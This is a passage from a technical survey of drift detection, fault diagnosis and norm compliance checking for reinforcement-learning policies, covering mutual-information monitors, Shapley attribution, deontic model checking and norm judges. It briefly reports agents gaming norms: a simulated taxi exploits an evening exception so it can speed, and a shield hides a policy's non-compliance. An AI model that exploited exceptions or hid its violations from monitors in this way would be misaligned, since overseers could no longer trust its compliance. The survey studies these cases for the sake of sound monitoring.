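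If so, both faults produce nearly the same pattern and differ mainly in size, which also depends on how severe the fault is. When Reid and colleagues raised the variance of the action noise to 1.0, I(S; S′) fell by 1.32 bits instead of 0.80, closer to the 1.83 bits for sensor noise. A severely faulty actuator could therefore look like a mildly faulty sensor.

The estimates are also uncertain. The paper reports one training run in detail and mentions that three others looked similar. Before the noise began, the policy used about 27 states and 150 actions, which gives about 4,000 possible combinations, twice the number of steps in a window. Estimates of mutual information from so few samples tend to be too high.

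The experiment also does not identify which of the three action dimensions is faulty. An engineer could extend it by computing mutual information separately for each direction, such as between the commanded displacement along x and the next distance along x. This would need less data, since 7 levels and 10 bins make only 70 combinations.

### A larger test with a weak alarm rule

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, followed this up with 21 policies for the half-cheetah. They subjected each policy to eight disturbances, including noise on actions, noise on observations, force impulses to the torso and 10% stronger gravity, for a total of 168 trials. Their main measure is

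P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

the share of the total uncertainty that the state–action pair and the next state have in common. The monitor also tracks the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the state and action are known, H(S′ | S, A), the reverse quantity H(S, A | S′), and the difference between them. It raises an alarm when any of the four moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline.

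This detected 89.3% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. The same rule applied to the reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows. Each of the four measures alone detected about 70%.

Hafez and colleagues did not test separately for false alarms, and their alarm rule checks the measures repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely. A normally distributed measure exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. Each trial continued for about 36,000 steps after the disturbance, or 120 non-overlapping windows of 300 steps. Over those windows, one measure would raise a false alarm with probability 28%, and four independent measures with probability 73%. The real measures are correlated, which lowers the figure, but their windows overlap, which gives them more chances to exceed the threshold. Some of the 89.3% is probably due to chance, as is some of the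 44.0%, so the advantage over reward is more convincing than the detection rate itself.

They expect changes in the surroundings mainly to raise H(S′ | S, A), and faults in the agent mainly to raise H(S, A | S′). They leave automatic attribution of faults to future work. This may be difficult if the measures change together. *Tri-Info* (2026) predicts failures of robot policies from eight entropy and mutual-information measures, and those that link states to actions had correlations of 0.95 or more.

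### Finding the faulty joint

Random noise is a poor substitute for many mechanical faults. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, studied robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When they locked one joint at a time, the arm passed through clearly different states than it did under action noise. A signature learned from noise may therefore not fit a locked joint.

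If engineers can simulate the faults they expect, they can train a network to recognise them. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot with an arm. The network reads the last five steps of leg data and outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints. In a demonstration where the faulty joint changed every second, it identified the right one within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps.

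The diagnosis also helped the robot stay upright. With one joint completely powerless, the robot survived 80.8% of simulated trials on average. It survived 52.5% when the leg policy ran without the estimated fault probabilities, and 29.4% with an earlier controller that had no fault tolerance. Zhong and colleagues also ran the controller on a real robot without further training.

However, knowing which joint has failed may not be enough to restore the behaviour. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, a policy that completed 96.6% of its tasks with a healthy arm completed 48.6% with one joint locked. They then gave a standard geometric controller the identity of the locked joint so that it could approximate each commanded movement with the remaining joints, but success fell slightly, to 46.8%. Each correction was reasonable on its own, but small errors accumulated and took the arm into states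 the policy had not encountered in training. A learned correction that also used recent history raised success to 55.2%.

The average does not show how widely success varied between joints. The policy completed no tasks with the second joint from the base locked, but completed 85% with the fifth locked. Increased friction also reduced success, although the arm could still reach every position.

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the commanded motion each joint still produces, rather than classifying the fault. One network makes this estimate by comparing commands with responses, and a second uses it to correct the policy's actions. All joints share the same estimator, so what it learns from one joint's faults applies to the others. On a joint that had never failed during training, success rose from 24.8% to 59.3%. In 30 trials on a real arm,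 the method succeeded 24 times, compared with 13 for a network of the same size without the shared estimator.

The method did worse than that comparison network when a joint lost only part of its power (62.3% against 64.1%) or part of its range (48.2% against 54.7%). This matters for detecting drift because wear usually weakens an actuator gradually before it fails.

### Diagnosis as a search for a consistent explanation

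A trained fault detector covers the faults in its training data and others that resemble them. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) propose a more general formulation, *RLDX*, in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*. The diagnoser has the policy, a simulator of the healthy system and a record of observed states. If the record is too unlikely under the policy and simulator, something has failed. A *diagnosis* is a set of assumed faults that would explain the record.

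If the policy and the environment are deterministic and the record is complete, the diagnoser can check each step by computing the policy's action, simulating the result and comparing it with the next recorded state. A mismatch identifies a faulty action. If transitions are random, an unusual next state may be due to chance. A random policy adds further uncertainty if the log omits the actions, since several commands may be possible in each state. Intermittent faults also enlarge the search because any step may have been faulty, so a run of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible fault histories.

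The formulation distinguishes two kinds of prior knowledge about faults:

- A *weak fault model* describes only normal behaviour. The diagnoser can conclude that the brake command no longer works properly, which is enough to take the cart out of service.
- A *strong fault model* also describes how particular faults behave, for example that worn brakes deliver half their force. Engineers can put this fault into the simulator and retrain the policy to allow for it.

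Diagnosis also requires choosing what counts as a component. A component can be an action, such as braking, or an action in a particular state. Using action-state pairs identifies both the faulty action and the state where it fails, but there are many more candidates to search.

Natan and colleagues published recorded faulty runs from seven standard environments, including pole balancing, a taxi simulation and the video game Pong. There are 10,000 runs for each environment except pole balancing, which has 3,000. Each fault mode is a function that maps the commanded action to the one executed, and it applies at each step with a set probability. The paper defines a problem and provides a test set, but proposes no algorithms. All seven environments have a short list of discrete actions, so the faults replace one action with another, and the benchmark has no equivalent of a steering motor that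 turns only 80% as far as commanded.

### Questioning an agent that has changed

In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) question the agent as well as using recorded runs. They start from an old description of the agent that lists what each action requires and what it changes. In their example, a rover could collect a rock sample with its battery at least half charged. After an update, it needs a full battery, but the mission planners don't know this.

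The method first compares the old description with a few recent observations to find entries that may have changed. Lost abilities are hard to find this way because the observations include only successful actions. Nayyar and colleagues therefore require the agent to plan optimally, and look for tasks that now take it more steps than they would under the old description. They treat the first action where the old and new plans differ as one that may have changed.

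The method then tests each suspect entry with queries. A query puts the agent into a chosen state in a simulator and has it attempt a sequence of actions. The response gives the number of actions the agent completed and the state it ended in. For example, a query could have the rover try to collect a sample with a half-charged battery. Each entry has three possible values (a condition must be true, must be false or doesn't matter), and the responses rule out the wrong ones.

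In the largest test, the description had 402 entries, half of which had changed. The method needed 61 queries on average, while an earlier method that learns the whole description from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest test, with 20 entries, the counts were 6.5 and 15. The method can miss changes that learning from scratch would find with enough queries, because it checks an entry only if an observation conflicts with it, and it had only ten observed actions to work from. When more than half the entries had changed, its description was at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains.

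Nayyar and colleagues assume that actions are deterministic and that the state is fully observable, which is rarely true of a robot. Their method also identifies which action has changed but not why, so it could give the same result for a worn drill and a faulty software update.

### Dividing a violation: the nearest permitted action

Suppose now that the machine works properly and the policy has commanded something forbidden. The cart is passing a person on its left, so it must drive more slowly the more it steers left. Speed is in metres per second and steering in radians, with left positive. The rule is

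speed + 0.5 × steering ≤ 1.

The policy commands a speed of 1.4 and steering of 0.2. The left side of the constraint is then 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.5. How much of this excess comes from speed, and how much from steering?

One approach is to find the smallest change that would make the command acceptable. Dalal and colleagues use this to correct unsafe actions before a machine carries them out. For a rule g·a ≤ b, where g lists the coefficients, the nearest permitted action to a is

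a* = a − λg, with λ = (g·a − b) / (g·g).

For the cart, g = (1, 0.5), so λ = 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The correction reduces speed by 0.4 and steering by 0.2, which gives a speed of 1.0 with the wheels straight. The change in speed removes 0.4 of the 0.5 excess, and the change in steering removes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This assigns 80% of the violation to speed and 20% to steering.

Real rules often limit the next state rather than the command. Dalal and colleagues therefore assume that the limited quantity changes by about g(s)·a in one step, and train a network to predict g in each state. They trained it on 1,000 runs of random actions per task. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this approximation to turn a limit on states into a limit on actions. The formula for λ assumes that at most one rule requires a correction at a time.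 Once the cart's brakes wear, engineers need to retrain the network on recent data before they use it to divide violations among the action dimensions.

The division depends on the units. Each dimension's share is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of the squares. If speed is in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, its coefficient in the rule becomes 1/3.6, or about 0.28, and its share falls from 80% to 24%. The nearest permitted action also changes. The cart now slows only from 1.4 to 1.28 metres per second, and steers 0.56 radians (32 degrees) to the right. If speed stays in metres per second but steering is in degrees, speed's share is more than 99.9%.

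Nothing physical has changed in these examples. The problem arises because "nearest" requires a distance, and the usual formula adds a squared speed to a squared angle, which treats a change of one kilometre per hour as equal to a change of one radian. A sensible remedy is to divide each dimension by its usable range. If the cart's speed can vary from 0 to 2 metres per second and its steering from −0.6 to 0.6 radians, speed gets 92%, whatever the original units.

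Another weakness is that the shares depend only on the rule's coefficients. Suppose the policy had commanded a speed of 0.9 and sharp left steering of 0.6. This also breaks the rule, by 0.2, and the method again assigns 80% to speed, although the steering looks like the unusual part. The nearest permitted action helps in deciding how to correct a command, but it does little to identify what was odd about the command.

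### Dividing a violation: Shapley values

*Shapley values* depend on the particular command. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has a majority alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third despite their different sizes.

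To apply the idea to a command, we start from a *reference action* that obeys the rule. We switch the dimensions one at a time from their reference values to their commanded values, and record how much each switch adds to the excess, which is zero whenever the action complies. We then average each dimension's contribution over all possible orders.

Let the reference for the cart be a speed of 0.8 with straight wheels, written (0.8, 0).

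| Order of switching | Added by speed | Added by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then steering | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Steering, then speed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Steering adds nothing to the excess when it comes first, because a speed of 0.8 with steering of 0.2 still complies with the constraint. The method assigns 90% of the excess to speed and 10% to steering.

These shares don't depend on units, since the method only evaluates the rule at particular physical actions, but they do depend on the reference. With a reference of (1, 0), speed gets 80%. With (0.8, 0.4), speed gets 110% and steering gets −10%. The negative share is legitimate because the reference steers further left than the command, so the commanded steering makes the violation smaller.

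The split also depends on how one measures the excess. If an action below the limit counts as a negative excess instead of zero, the reference (0.8, 0) has an excess of −0.2. The method then divides a total change of 0.7 and assigns 86% of it to speed.

The two approaches are closely related, because choosing the units in effect chooses a reference action. When speed is in metres per second, the nearest permitted action is (1, 0), and using it as the reference gives the same 80%. For any single linear rule, Shapley values with the nearest permitted action as reference match the division by nearest action. With speed in kilometres per hour, they give 24%.

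### What to report

"Speed caused 80% of the violation" means little by itself. A useful report gives the command, the rule and the excess in physical units, then explains how the percentage was calculated. If the calculation used the nearest permitted action, the report states how each dimension was scaled. If it used Shapley values, the report states the reference action, why it was chosen and how actions below the limit were treated.

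The right reference depends on what the engineer wants to know. The command that the released policy would have given in the same state is a sensible reference for finding what has changed since release. If the policy has stayed frozen, this command is identical to the current one, so neither dimension gets any share. This is correct, because the cause must then lie in the surroundings, the machine or the rule. The nearest permitted action, with each dimension scaled by its range, is more suitable for finding a small correction. If several reasonable references give different answers about which dimension contributes most, the report should include the range of answers.

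It also helps to state how far each dimension would have to move on its own to satisfy the constraint. The cart could comply by slowing to 0.9 metres per second without changing its steering, or by steering 0.8 radians to the right at its current speed. Calculating these changes doesn't require a reference action, and their meaning doesn't depend on the units. If the steering can turn only 0.6 radians, steering alone can't make this command comply.

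Calculating Shapley values for action dimensions usually takes little compute. It requires evaluating the rule for every subset of dimensions, which is 4 evaluations for the cart and 64 for the half-cheetah's six torques. If the rule concerns later states, each evaluation requires a simulation.

### Shapley values for what the policy observes

Recent Shapley methods for reinforcement learning divide credit among the features of a state, such as the distance to a person, rather than among action dimensions. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain:

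- *Behaviour* is the probability that the policy takes a certain action. The method compares this probability with its average when the policy knows only some features.
- *Outcomes* are the rewards the policy goes on to collect. The method computes how they would change if the policy had to choose its action in this state from only some features.
- *Predictions* are estimates of those future rewards, and the method treats them in the same way as behaviour.

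For example, to explain why the cart brakes when a person is 2 metres away, the method needs the cart's average probability of braking across all states with a person at that distance, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The visitation distribution thus serves the same purpose as the reference action, so the explanation for a given state can change when the surroundings change, even if the policy is frozen.

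The exact calculation averages over the states for every subset of features, so with n features the number of terms grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. Their largest version has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. An exact explanation would need around 2 × 10²² terms, so nobody can check the estimates against exact values at that size. The two networks still converged after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates, roughly as many as with 24 features.

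If the policy is still learning, the explanation networks have to be updated frequently. Errors rose sharply while the policy was improving fast if the networks were updated only once or twice per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or more updates. Beechey and Şimşek tested only discrete actions and have not tried the method on a deployed system.

None of the three targets is a constraint violation, and the experiments with the faster method do not test one either. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, also computes Shapley values for state features, but it uses them to explain the estimated future reward of an action. Because costs have the same form as rewards, an engineer could in principle replace the reward with the cost to find which features contribute to future violations. It is not yet known whether the results would be good enough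 to guide a repair.

A test on faulty sensors gives some reason for caution. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) simulated 37 sensor faults on a four-legged robot with a frozen policy. They trained two simpler models to imitate the policy and used each to find the faulty sensor. The first model adds separate contributions from each sensor to a regular walking rhythm. The second uses decision trees, with Shapley values dividing its output among the sensors. Both models imitated the healthy policy equally well, but the additive model identified 27 of the 37 faults and the Shapley values only 5. A method based on the policy's own gradients, which requires access to its network, identified 33.

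Ziegler and colleagues then corrected the readings of whichever sensor each method had identified as faulty. Without repair, the robot walked successfully in 259 of 640 trials. Repairs based on the additive model raised this to 429, close to the 451 possible when the faulty sensor was known. Repairs based on the Shapley values gave 277, which is not significantly better than no repair. The comparison somewhat favours the additive model, because they had chosen 10 of the faults partly on its early results. The two models also flagged different moments as abnormal, so the poor result may not be due to the Shapley values alone.

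## Ethical obligations in small simulated worlds: checking and correcting a policy against norms

Dividing a violation among action dimensions works if the rule is a formula with a limit, such as speed + 0.5 × steering ≤ 1. Many rules that people expect a machine to follow have a different form. A *norm* states what ought to happen, and it can still matter after the machine has broken it. Researchers have mostly studied norms for reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds, where they can list every state.

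### What norms add to numerical limits

Suppose the hospital adds four instructions for its delivery cart:

- The cart may use the staff lift. This is a *permission*. The cart can't break it, but a monitor should not count journeys in the lift as violations.
- The cart must not enter the wards at night, unless it is carrying blood for a transfusion. This is a prohibition with an *exception*.
- The cart must make way for patients' beds, and it must not block a fire door. In one narrow corridor the only place to pull over is in front of a fire door, so the two norms *conflict*.
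- If the cart does block a fire door, it must move away within ten seconds. This is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which arises only once the cart has broken another duty.

The first two fit the kind of temporal formula used earlier for the duty to wait, which had an exception for fire alarms. Conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations are harder. If the cart must obey both conflicting obligations at every step, no policy is acceptable in that corridor. For the contrary-to-duty case, suppose a formula requires the cart never to block the fire door, and to move away within ten seconds if it does. Once the cart has blocked the door, the whole formula is false whatever happens next, so a cart that leaves at once violates it just as much as one that stays all night.

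*Deontic logic* deals with this by separating what ought to be the case from what is the case. It has symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission. For instance, O(a | b) means that a is obligatory when b holds.

### Checking a policy against an obligation

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) develops a deontic logic for policies. Its main example is a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The drone loses a point per step and earns ten at the hospital, so the highest-scoring policy takes the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. The designers want the drone to have at least a 75% chance of avoiding the playground.

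The logic represents the future as a tree. Each branch is one possible course of events, whose value is its total discounted reward, and choosing an action rules out some branches. An agent "sees to it" that A if A holds on every branch its choice leaves open. It *ought* to see to it that A if every optimal choice guarantees A, where "optimal" means with the highest expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend this from single actions to whole policies, so the drone ought to ensure A if every optimal policy ensures A. A can be a statement about probability, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground".

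This definition derives duties from rewards, which may seem the wrong way round, since a drone with a careless reward would have careless duties. But it makes for a useful test. The designers write down the obligation they want, and the test shows whether the reward they chose leads to it. The *model checker*, a program that tests a model against a logical formula, works in three steps:

1. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, finds the policy with the highest expected reward. If several policies tie, the checker picks one.
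2. The checker deletes every transition that this policy would never use. The remaining model contains chance but no choices.
3. Storm, an existing verification program, computes the probability that a run of this model satisfies the rule. The checker compares it with the threshold.

For the drone, the probability is close to zero, so the check fails. The checker can also handle much larger models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked 20 formulas on a version of pole balancing with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. The obligations for which they give times took 21 to 25 seconds each on an ordinary laptop processor.

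An operator could apply the last two steps to a deployed policy, using transition probabilities estimated from recent logs. A failed check would mean that the environment had changed enough that the policy no longer met the required probability.

### Correcting the policy with gradients

The same model helps to find which decisions to change. The probability of compliance, f, depends on the policy's action probabilities π(a | s), and a system of linear equations gives the derivative of f with respect to each of them. The drone has 64 derivatives, one for each of four actions in 16 states. A large derivative means that the action in that state strongly affects compliance, so the gradient is also a form of localisation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that changing only some of the 64 probabilities often worked well, although changing all of them gave the highest compliance.

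The gradient of the expected reward usually points elsewhere. Suppose a drone has only one decision to make. The short route avoids the playground in 10% of flights and earns 140 on average, and the long route avoids it in 95% and earns 100. If the drone takes the short route with probability p, then

f = 0.95 − 0.85p, and the expected reward is 100 + 40p.

The *alternating* method follows the gradient of f while f is below 0.75, which lowers p. Otherwise it follows the gradient of the reward, which raises p. It settles near p = 0.24, with an expected reward of about 109.

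One other method follows the average of the two gradients. Another uses no gradients and searches along the line between the policy with the highest reward and the one with the highest compliance. The table gives the approximate results for the simulated drone.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | Near 1 | 110 |
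| Average gradient | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method earns more reward because it breaks the norm as often as the threshold allows. A threshold of 75% lets the drone cross the playground in one flight out of four if that saves time, so choosing the threshold is an ethical decision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want the threshold to come from a risk analysis and to reflect the risk that stakeholders will accept. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that such thresholds may look arbitrary, but that engineers often derive them from component failure rates.

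In a further test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used 24 random worlds of 12 × 12 squares. The agent did not know the rewards at the start. Each coin was worth five points, but the agent had to avoid squares with coins with probability above 0.75. During exploration, a shield blocked any move that would break this obligation. With alternating updates, the policy's average probability of compliance rose towards the threshold but levelled off below it. When the updates followed only the reward, the shield still prevented every violation, but without it the policy would have complied less than 20% of the time. A lack of violations while a shield is active is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself complies, so a monitor should also count how often the shield intervenes.

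The checker can also test contrary-to-duty obligations. In one version, the drone's first duty is to reach a safety checkpoint on its next move. To test what it ought to do if the wind carries it north instead, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced it north and ran the check from there. Its new duty was to return to the start, where it could try again.

One rule allowed the drone to cross the playground if its cargo had been inspected at the checkpoint. But the policy has no memory, so it could not switch to the shorter route after the inspection. Policies that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, so avoiding the playground remained the better choice.

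Makarova and Abbas replace the gradients with a search that changes one state's action at a time. It starts from a policy that meets the obligation, and in each state it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance above the threshold. They prove that the search ends at a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better policy may exist. Random exploration helps the search find better policies, but on a six-state problem with a hazard to avoid, it found the best one in at most 42 of 100 runs. The method does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

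### Judges that decide whether an action breaks a norm

Other work uses a separate component to detect when the agent has broken a norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to determine, from the current state and the applicable norms, whether to punish the agent during training. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead describes each violation with a temporal formula and attaches a penalty to it. These formulas and penalties cover exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations. The method penalises violations rather than rewarding compliance because an agent technically complies with any norm that isn't in force, and could collect rewards for this by prolonging its run.

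Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents **π-NoCCHIO**, in which the judge combines the views of several stakeholders. In the main example, the agent is a self-driving taxi, and the stakeholders are the taxi company and the police. To judge a state, the system goes through four steps:

1. It turns the state into simple facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "car park within 40 metres".
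2. Each stakeholder's model turns these facts into arguments about whether a norm applies.
3. The system works out which arguments survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers.
4. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

Suppose the taxi has stopped on the road, which a norm forbids. The company's model includes the argument that taxis are exempt. The police model includes the counterargument that a nearby car park cancels the exemption. No argument attacks the counterargument, so the norm applies and the taxi has broken it.

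The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz gives the following values for a taxi about to pick up a customer in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
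| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | No stopping |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | None |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | None |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 | No speeding |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h and stops at the car park. If the designers had instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, any penalty below 40 would have left stopping on the road with a score above 60, and the taxi would have broken the norm. Alcaraz objects that a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty if rewards have no upper limit.

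### Why a separate signal for each norm localises better

A penalty mixed into the reward is also hard to interpret. With a penalty of 30, stopping on the road has a value of 70, and nobody can tell from that number whether it includes a violation. A separate count of violations removes this ambiguity, but it is 1 for both stopping on the road and speeding. In π-NoCCHIO, the judges can also report each norm separately, as in the last column of the table.

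Monitoring only the total number of violations can miss drift in individual norms. Suppose that, on each delivery, a delivery cart used to speed near people 12 times and fail to wait at crossings twice. After new brakes and a software update, it speeds five times and fails to wait nine times. The total is still 14, so a monitor of the total detects no change, while a separate monitor for each norm shows that the cart now fails to wait much more often.

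Separate estimates of future violations can also help to find the decision that caused a violation. If the cart enters a corridor too fast to stop, the expected number of speeding violations should jump at the entrance, several steps before the violation itself. However, like the Q-values behind SMARLA, a frozen policy's estimates go out of date when the surroundings change. The taxi experiments used only the total number of violations, so the benefit of separate estimates for finding the decision is inferred from the design, not measured.

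In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat every norm as a separate objective with its own estimate and weight. Once the agent has learned a norm's estimate, the operator can switch the norm off by setting its weight to zero, and back on later, without retraining. To settle conflicts between norms, the method ranks them and calculates penalties large enough to enforce the ranking.

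When almost every action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, an agent that follows a strict ranking may neglect its task and all other norms to reduce that risk slightly. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe this problem in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. To avoid it, they let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one, and they search for suitable penalties by trial. They demonstrate this with neural-network policies in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states than the earlier methods could handle.

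Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid with three norms and two stakeholders. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. In a variant where waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, the agent exploited an exception to the norm against speeding. The exception covered taxis running late in the evening, so the agent waited for the evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. Counting violations alone would miss it, but also recording how often each exception applies could reveal it.

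### Labelling each step with the status of a rule

Some duties extend over many steps, and it helps to know how far a run has progressed with each of them. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, apply a method called *rule status assessment*. It takes a recorded run and a rule in temporal logic, and gives the rule one of four statuses at each step:

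- *Active*: the run obeys the rule, and whether it does still depends on what happens from this step on.
- *Satisfied*: this is the last step at which the rule is active.
- *Inactive*: the run obeys the rule, but the rule demands nothing at this step.
- *Violated*: the run breaks the rule.

Suppose someone steps in front of the cart at step 1, and the cart must wait until the path is clear. The table shows the status of this duty, assessed from step 1, in two short runs.

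| Step | First run | Status | Second run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person crosses, cart waits | Active | Person crosses, cart waits | Violated |
| 2 | Cart waits | Active | Cart waits | Violated |
| 3 | Person is behind a pillar, cart waits | Active | Person is behind a pillar, cart drives on | Violated |
| 4 | Path is clear | Satisfied | Path is clear | Violated |
| 5 | Cart drives on | Inactive | Cart drives on | Violated |

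The cart does nothing wrong until step 3 of the second run, but the duty counts as violated from step 1 because "violated" describes the whole run from the chosen starting point. To find the faulty step, an engineer has to assess the parts of the rule, "waiting" and "clear", at each step. Step 3 is the first at which both are false. The two runs are still identical at step 2, so the method needs complete runs to tell them apart.

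Brindise and colleagues used the method to follow an agent learning to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. After 20 rounds of training, the agent picked up the key in 21 of 25 runs but opened the door in only one of them. After 40 rounds, it completed both stages in 11 of 25. The average reward rose during training, but it would not have shown that the agent was failing between the key and the door. Comparing logs from before and after a policy's release in the same way could show which stage of a duty has started to fail.

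They also built an interactive version where the user picks a step and sees the status of every rule and its parts. On a Minecraft run of 3,400 steps with five rules, each query took about 2.5 seconds. At step 600, the query showed that the agent could not yet make a stone pickaxe because it had a stick but no stone.

### Norms that appear after training

A changed rule is one of the four sources of drift, and retraining for a new norm takes time. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) correct the policy's decisions while it runs, without changing the policy. They use *answer-set programming*, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them.

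The program contains the new norm, a model of how the world changes, the current state and the policy's ranking of the available actions. At each step, the solver plans the next k actions. It penalises each violation and weighs the penalties against the policy's preferences, so the agent departs from its usual behaviour mainly where the norm requires it. If other things in the world move unpredictably, the solver evaluates the plan against every move they could make. The agent carries out the first action, and the solver plans again. To save time, the solver can consider only the area around the agent.

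The table shows results for four tasks. The first two use a 100 × 100 grid that the agent crosses to reach a target. In the last, a network router must discard news items after 10 time steps and keep government content for at least 20.

| Task and new norm | Violations, policy alone | Violations, with planning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden with plants: do not kill | 11.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 seconds per step |
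| Garden with plants and moving frogs: do not kill | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 seconds per step |
| Pac-Man, largest maze: do not eat ghosts | 2.28 | 0.03 | Average score down from 2,581 to 2,212 |
| Router, scenario with most violations | 2,451 | 128 | Cache hits down from 10 to 7 |

The Pac-Man results are averages over 1,000 games. The agent won 88% of them with planning and 81% without, and planning took at most 54 milliseconds on average. Looking further ahead usually helped, but computation time rose steeply when the world was unpredictable. In the garden with frogs, considering a larger area raised the time per step from 1.4 to 6.5 seconds without reducing violations. In another router scenario, violations of the norm on government content fell only from 95 to 88, because there were too many such items to fit in the cache.

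Adam and Eiter present the method as an interim measure until engineers have retrained the policy, for example by restarting training from the states where it broke the rule. The method needs a separate monitor to detect violations first and, like a shield, an accurate model of the world. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out that it handles only norms that must hold continuously. A duty to act before a deadline therefore needs a workaround, such as adding a timer to the state. The router test used a similar workaround, tracking the age of each item.

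### Who writes and labels the norms

All these methods require someone to express the norms in logic and to label each state with the facts the norms refer to, such as "person crossing" or "car park nearby". Labelling is easy in a grid world, but a real cart has to infer the labels from its sensors, and a mistake can affect both the policy and the monitor. If the cart fails to recognise a wheelchair user, it may neither give way nor record a violation.

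Neufeld and colleagues concede that labels are a strong assumption for many real problems, but argue that another technique, such as object detection in images, could supply them, so researchers can study compliance separately. That is a fair way to divide up the research, but an operator's violation rate is still only as reliable as the labels, and people would have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

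Writing the norms is also laborious, especially the exceptions. Alcaraz acknowledges that this limits how far the approach can scale, and proposes an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour. Somebody still has to supply the norms, and the algorithm might mistake a common violation for an exception. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas defend writing norms more generally, arguing that the usual alternative, adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well, involves the same moral trade-offs but makes them harder to see. This seems right for detecting drift in particular, because a monitor can't report violations of a rule that nobody has stated.

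Disagreement about the norms is harder to handle. In π-NoCCHIO, stakeholders don't have to agree on a single ethical model, because each has its own set of arguments. After an accident, investigators can reconnect these models to see which norms applied. But when two arguments attack each other, the judge decides between them using a fixed ranking of the stakeholders, which somebody has to choose. If the ranking doesn't settle the dispute, the norm does not apply, so no violation is recorded. A hospital might prefer the opposite default for norms that protect patients. It could also log disputed cases separately and review the norm if their number rose.

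## ε-retrain: restarting training from the states where a rule was broken

Once operators know where a policy breaks a rule, they can retrain it there. Ordinary training does this inefficiently because every episode begins in a standard starting state, and the policy may seldom reach the states where it fails. One remedy is to start some episodes near those states.

The practice of choosing starting states is older than its use for constraints. According to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, spreading the starting states more evenly improves learning, even when performance is measured from the original starting states. ε-retrain and Reintrainer, both first posted in 2024, focus training on violations of a stated rule. ε-retrain changes where episodes start, while Reintrainer changes the reward.

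### How ε-retrain builds and uses its areas

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, add four steps to an ordinary training algorithm:

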